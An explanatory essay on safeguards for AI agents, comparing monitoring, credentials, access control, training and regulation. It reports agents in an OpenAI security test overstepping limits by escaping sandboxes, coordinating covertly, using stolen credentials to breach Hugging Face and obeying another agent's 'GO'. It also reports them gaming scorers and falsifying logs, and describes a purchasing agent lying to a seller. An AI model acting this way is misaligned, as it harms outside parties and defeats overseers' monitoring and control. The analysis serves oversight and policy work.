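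Some monitors work before an action and others after it. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, an "auto-review" model examines tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors alert researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

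Access to an agent's reasoning is especially useful against deception. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in its reasoning, "We have no other offer, but claiming one at $170 should work." A monitor that reads this can stop the message without any data on flour prices, while a filter that only compares messages with the agent's records could miss the lie.

Monitoring can fail because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, or because the monitor misjudges what it reads. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 will produce 100 false alarms per million actions, and people have to deal with those quickly enough to catch the real ones. Monitoring also requires records that the agent can't alter, and it protects only the systems where someone has turned it on.

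The merchant also has to rely on the software firm or its model provider to run the monitor, and the firm might ignore an alert about a lie that saved its customer money. The merchant can't easily check for itself, because developers treat raw reasoning as commercially sensitive. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, OpenAI let it publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

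### Regulating developers

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that describe how they will test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will add as those capabilities grow. Such a framework is itself a declaration, so it binds the developer only if someone can detect a breach and impose a consequence. A law can require developers to publish a framework and follow it, and auditors can check whether they do, as under the state audit laws discussed earlier. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no rule covers, though victims usually have to prove their case after they have been harmed.

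Outside investigators can learn a lot if they have enough access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for a report that documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of those agents tried to hide what they had done. A regulator could make such access compulsory.

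Training, monitoring and regulation don't identify an agent to a counterparty. If 5,000 firms build agents on the same model, an audit of the model's developer gives a merchant the same information about all of those agents and doesn't show which firm's agent sent a message.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill proposed by US Senator Mark Warner, would come closer. It was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues described it in August 2026. Agent providers would register with the FTC, which would list trusted providers that met basic privacy and security standards. The merchant could then look up the software firm, but would still need a credential to link a particular message to the firm and to the bakery.

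The draft also forbids agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues would go further and impose a duty of loyalty on developers and on companies that deploy agents, especially in fields such as finance and health. They argue that disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough, because users may never see the options an agent rejected. They also consider existing laws poorly suited to this problem. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use, so it may not cover an agent that quietly favours products that earn its provider a commission.

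A duty of loyalty would protect the bakery, as the agent's user, but might not help the merchant selling to it. An agent that invents a competing offer to save the bakery $20 is still being loyal to it. Protecting sellers would require a separate legal duty to be honest with them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers (sandboxes) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harmful activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

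Some tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that should have worked alone found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board. Some agents then reached the internet and found other people's exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

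Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Both say the agents were pursuing a better score and that some recognised they were exceeding their task. Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

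Most of the evidence comes from the company involved, OpenAI, which had outside security advisers check its main findings. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher also spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts with help from AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR states that it removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases the report points out.

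### What could have stopped the attack

The investigators did not compare all the mechanisms discussed so far, so the answers in this part are analysis rather than their findings.

Access controls had the best chance of preventing the attack, because the agents had to leave their sandboxes to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI had such controls, but agents got past them through previously unknown flaws in a service that many sandboxes shared. A second barrier that didn't depend on that service might have stopped the agents. OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal.

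Better credentials would probably have limited the attack. Many agents used the same OpenAI credential for the shared service, and they built their first message board with it. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent was doing what, but they would not necessarily have stopped the messages. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, and agents had built another board by 8 July. At Hugging Face, the key-bound tokens that NIST recommends would have made the exposed credentials useless by themselves. The agents would then have needed another way in, and they had already shown that they could find new flaws.

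A signed chain of delegation could have shown that the "GO" message carried no authority, since an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have. But the signature check would have to control what the agent can do, because a model that only reads about the check can ignore it or accept another agent's word.

Monitoring might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. Staff had also received earlier warnings. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that it did not need to stop.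 Another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it promptly. The agents sent an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half-hour over the five days METR studied.

The agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. If both are right, the falsifications didn't affect OpenAI's monitors because those monitors use a different record from the one the agents altered.

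Training could have made the attack less likely, but it had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded agents for cheating or tampering with their environment, and such behaviour increased during one of the internal model's training runs. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and harness that OpenAI uses in its products reduced models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold, so how dangerous a model is can depend heavily on its configuration.

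A law that applied only to released products would not have covered this incident, since the main model was never meant for release. A duty to use safeguards during internal testing might have prevented it, and a duty to report serious incidents could have prompted a closer look at the warnings in May and June. Liability would have given OpenAI another reason to spend money on both.

The remaining mechanisms would have done little. Registration might have helped Hugging Face trace the attack sooner if the agents' traffic had carried their IDs, but the agents were using other people's accounts. Attestation would only have confirmed that OpenAI was running the model it meant to run. A certificate for the product version would not have covered a research model with its safeguards off. The agents would have lost nothing if a deposit had been forfeited, and OpenAI, which would have lost the money,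 already didn't want the attack.

### When a credentialed agent misleads a seller

Suppose the purchasing agent is registered, carries a valid credential and runs on attested software. The flour merchant asks $190 for an order. The agent falsely claims that another mill has offered $170, and the merchant matches that price. The agent pays on time and stays below its $200 limit, but its lie leaves the merchant $20 worse off.

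The mechanisms that could do little about the Hugging Face attack are more useful here. The credential links the agent to the bakery and the software firm, so the merchant knows whom to pursue. If the marketplace requires dated copies of competing offers, the merchant can ask for one, and a deposit can cover the $20. Isolation, which mattered most at OpenAI, doesn't help, because the agent has to talk to sellers to do its job.

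The merchant may never suspect that the competing offer was invented, because real ones are common. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in and had to find out who, whereas the merchant knows who the buyer is but has to find out whether anything went wrong. Only the agent's training, the firm's monitor or a rule that blocks undocumented offers could have stopped the lie before it worked.

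### Failures and mechanisms compared

The table rates each mechanism against seven failures. "Yes" means that the mechanism normally prevents or reveals the failure if it works as designed, and "partly" means that it helps only if further conditions are met. The ratings are based on analysis of the evidence so far.

| | Unknown operator | Swapped model | Added tool | Forbidden action | Harmful use of permitted actions | Deception | Unregistered agent |
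|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, if the registry checks who the operator is | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Credentials | Yes, if the issuer checks who the operator is | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Attestation | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Certification | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Access control | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
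| Deposits, expulsion and contracts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Training | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Monitoring | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Regulation of developers | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No mechanism is rated "yes" for deception or for harmful use of permitted actions. Both depend on what the agent intends and what other people know, which are hard to reduce to a rule or a signature. The mechanisms that help with these failures are less certain to work, and several rely on a model's judgement.

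Training, monitoring and regulation are useful for dealing with unregistered agents. An agent that avoids every credential check is still shaped by its model's training, and the developer can monitor it if it uses the model through the developer's service. Neither safeguard is dependable for open-weight models, because an operator can retrain them and run them on its own machines.

Some mechanisms make up for what others lack. A credential can show who is responsible for an agent, and attestation can show which software is running and whether it includes the promised access controls. Enforcing a deposit requires evidence of a breach, which a monitor or dated copies can provide. Training reduces how often an agent attempts forbidden actions, and access controls block many of the remaining attempts.

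The benefit of combining mechanisms depends on how independently they fail. Suppose an access control misses one harmful action in 100 and a monitor misses one in ten. If their failures are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past both. But if the agent can get past the access control by falsifying a record that the monitor also reads, the monitor may miss every action the access control missed, which would leave the combined rate at one in 100.

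Registration and credentials can fail together when both rely on the same clerk's identity check. An impostor who deceives the clerk gets both documents, and the credential makes the registration more convincing without adding an independent check. Certification and developers' tests of adherence can also fail together if a model can distinguish both from ordinary use. An agent and its monitor can fail together if they are built on the same model.

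Deposits, expulsion, contracts and liability all depend on someone discovering the breach. If the merchant never learns that the $170 offer was false, a larger deposit and a stricter contract change nothing. Monitoring could reveal the lie, but the software firm controls the monitor and would have to report its own agent. The marketplace could reduce this conflict of interest by having an independent reviewer read a random sample of negotiations, including the agent's reasoning where the model provider allows it.
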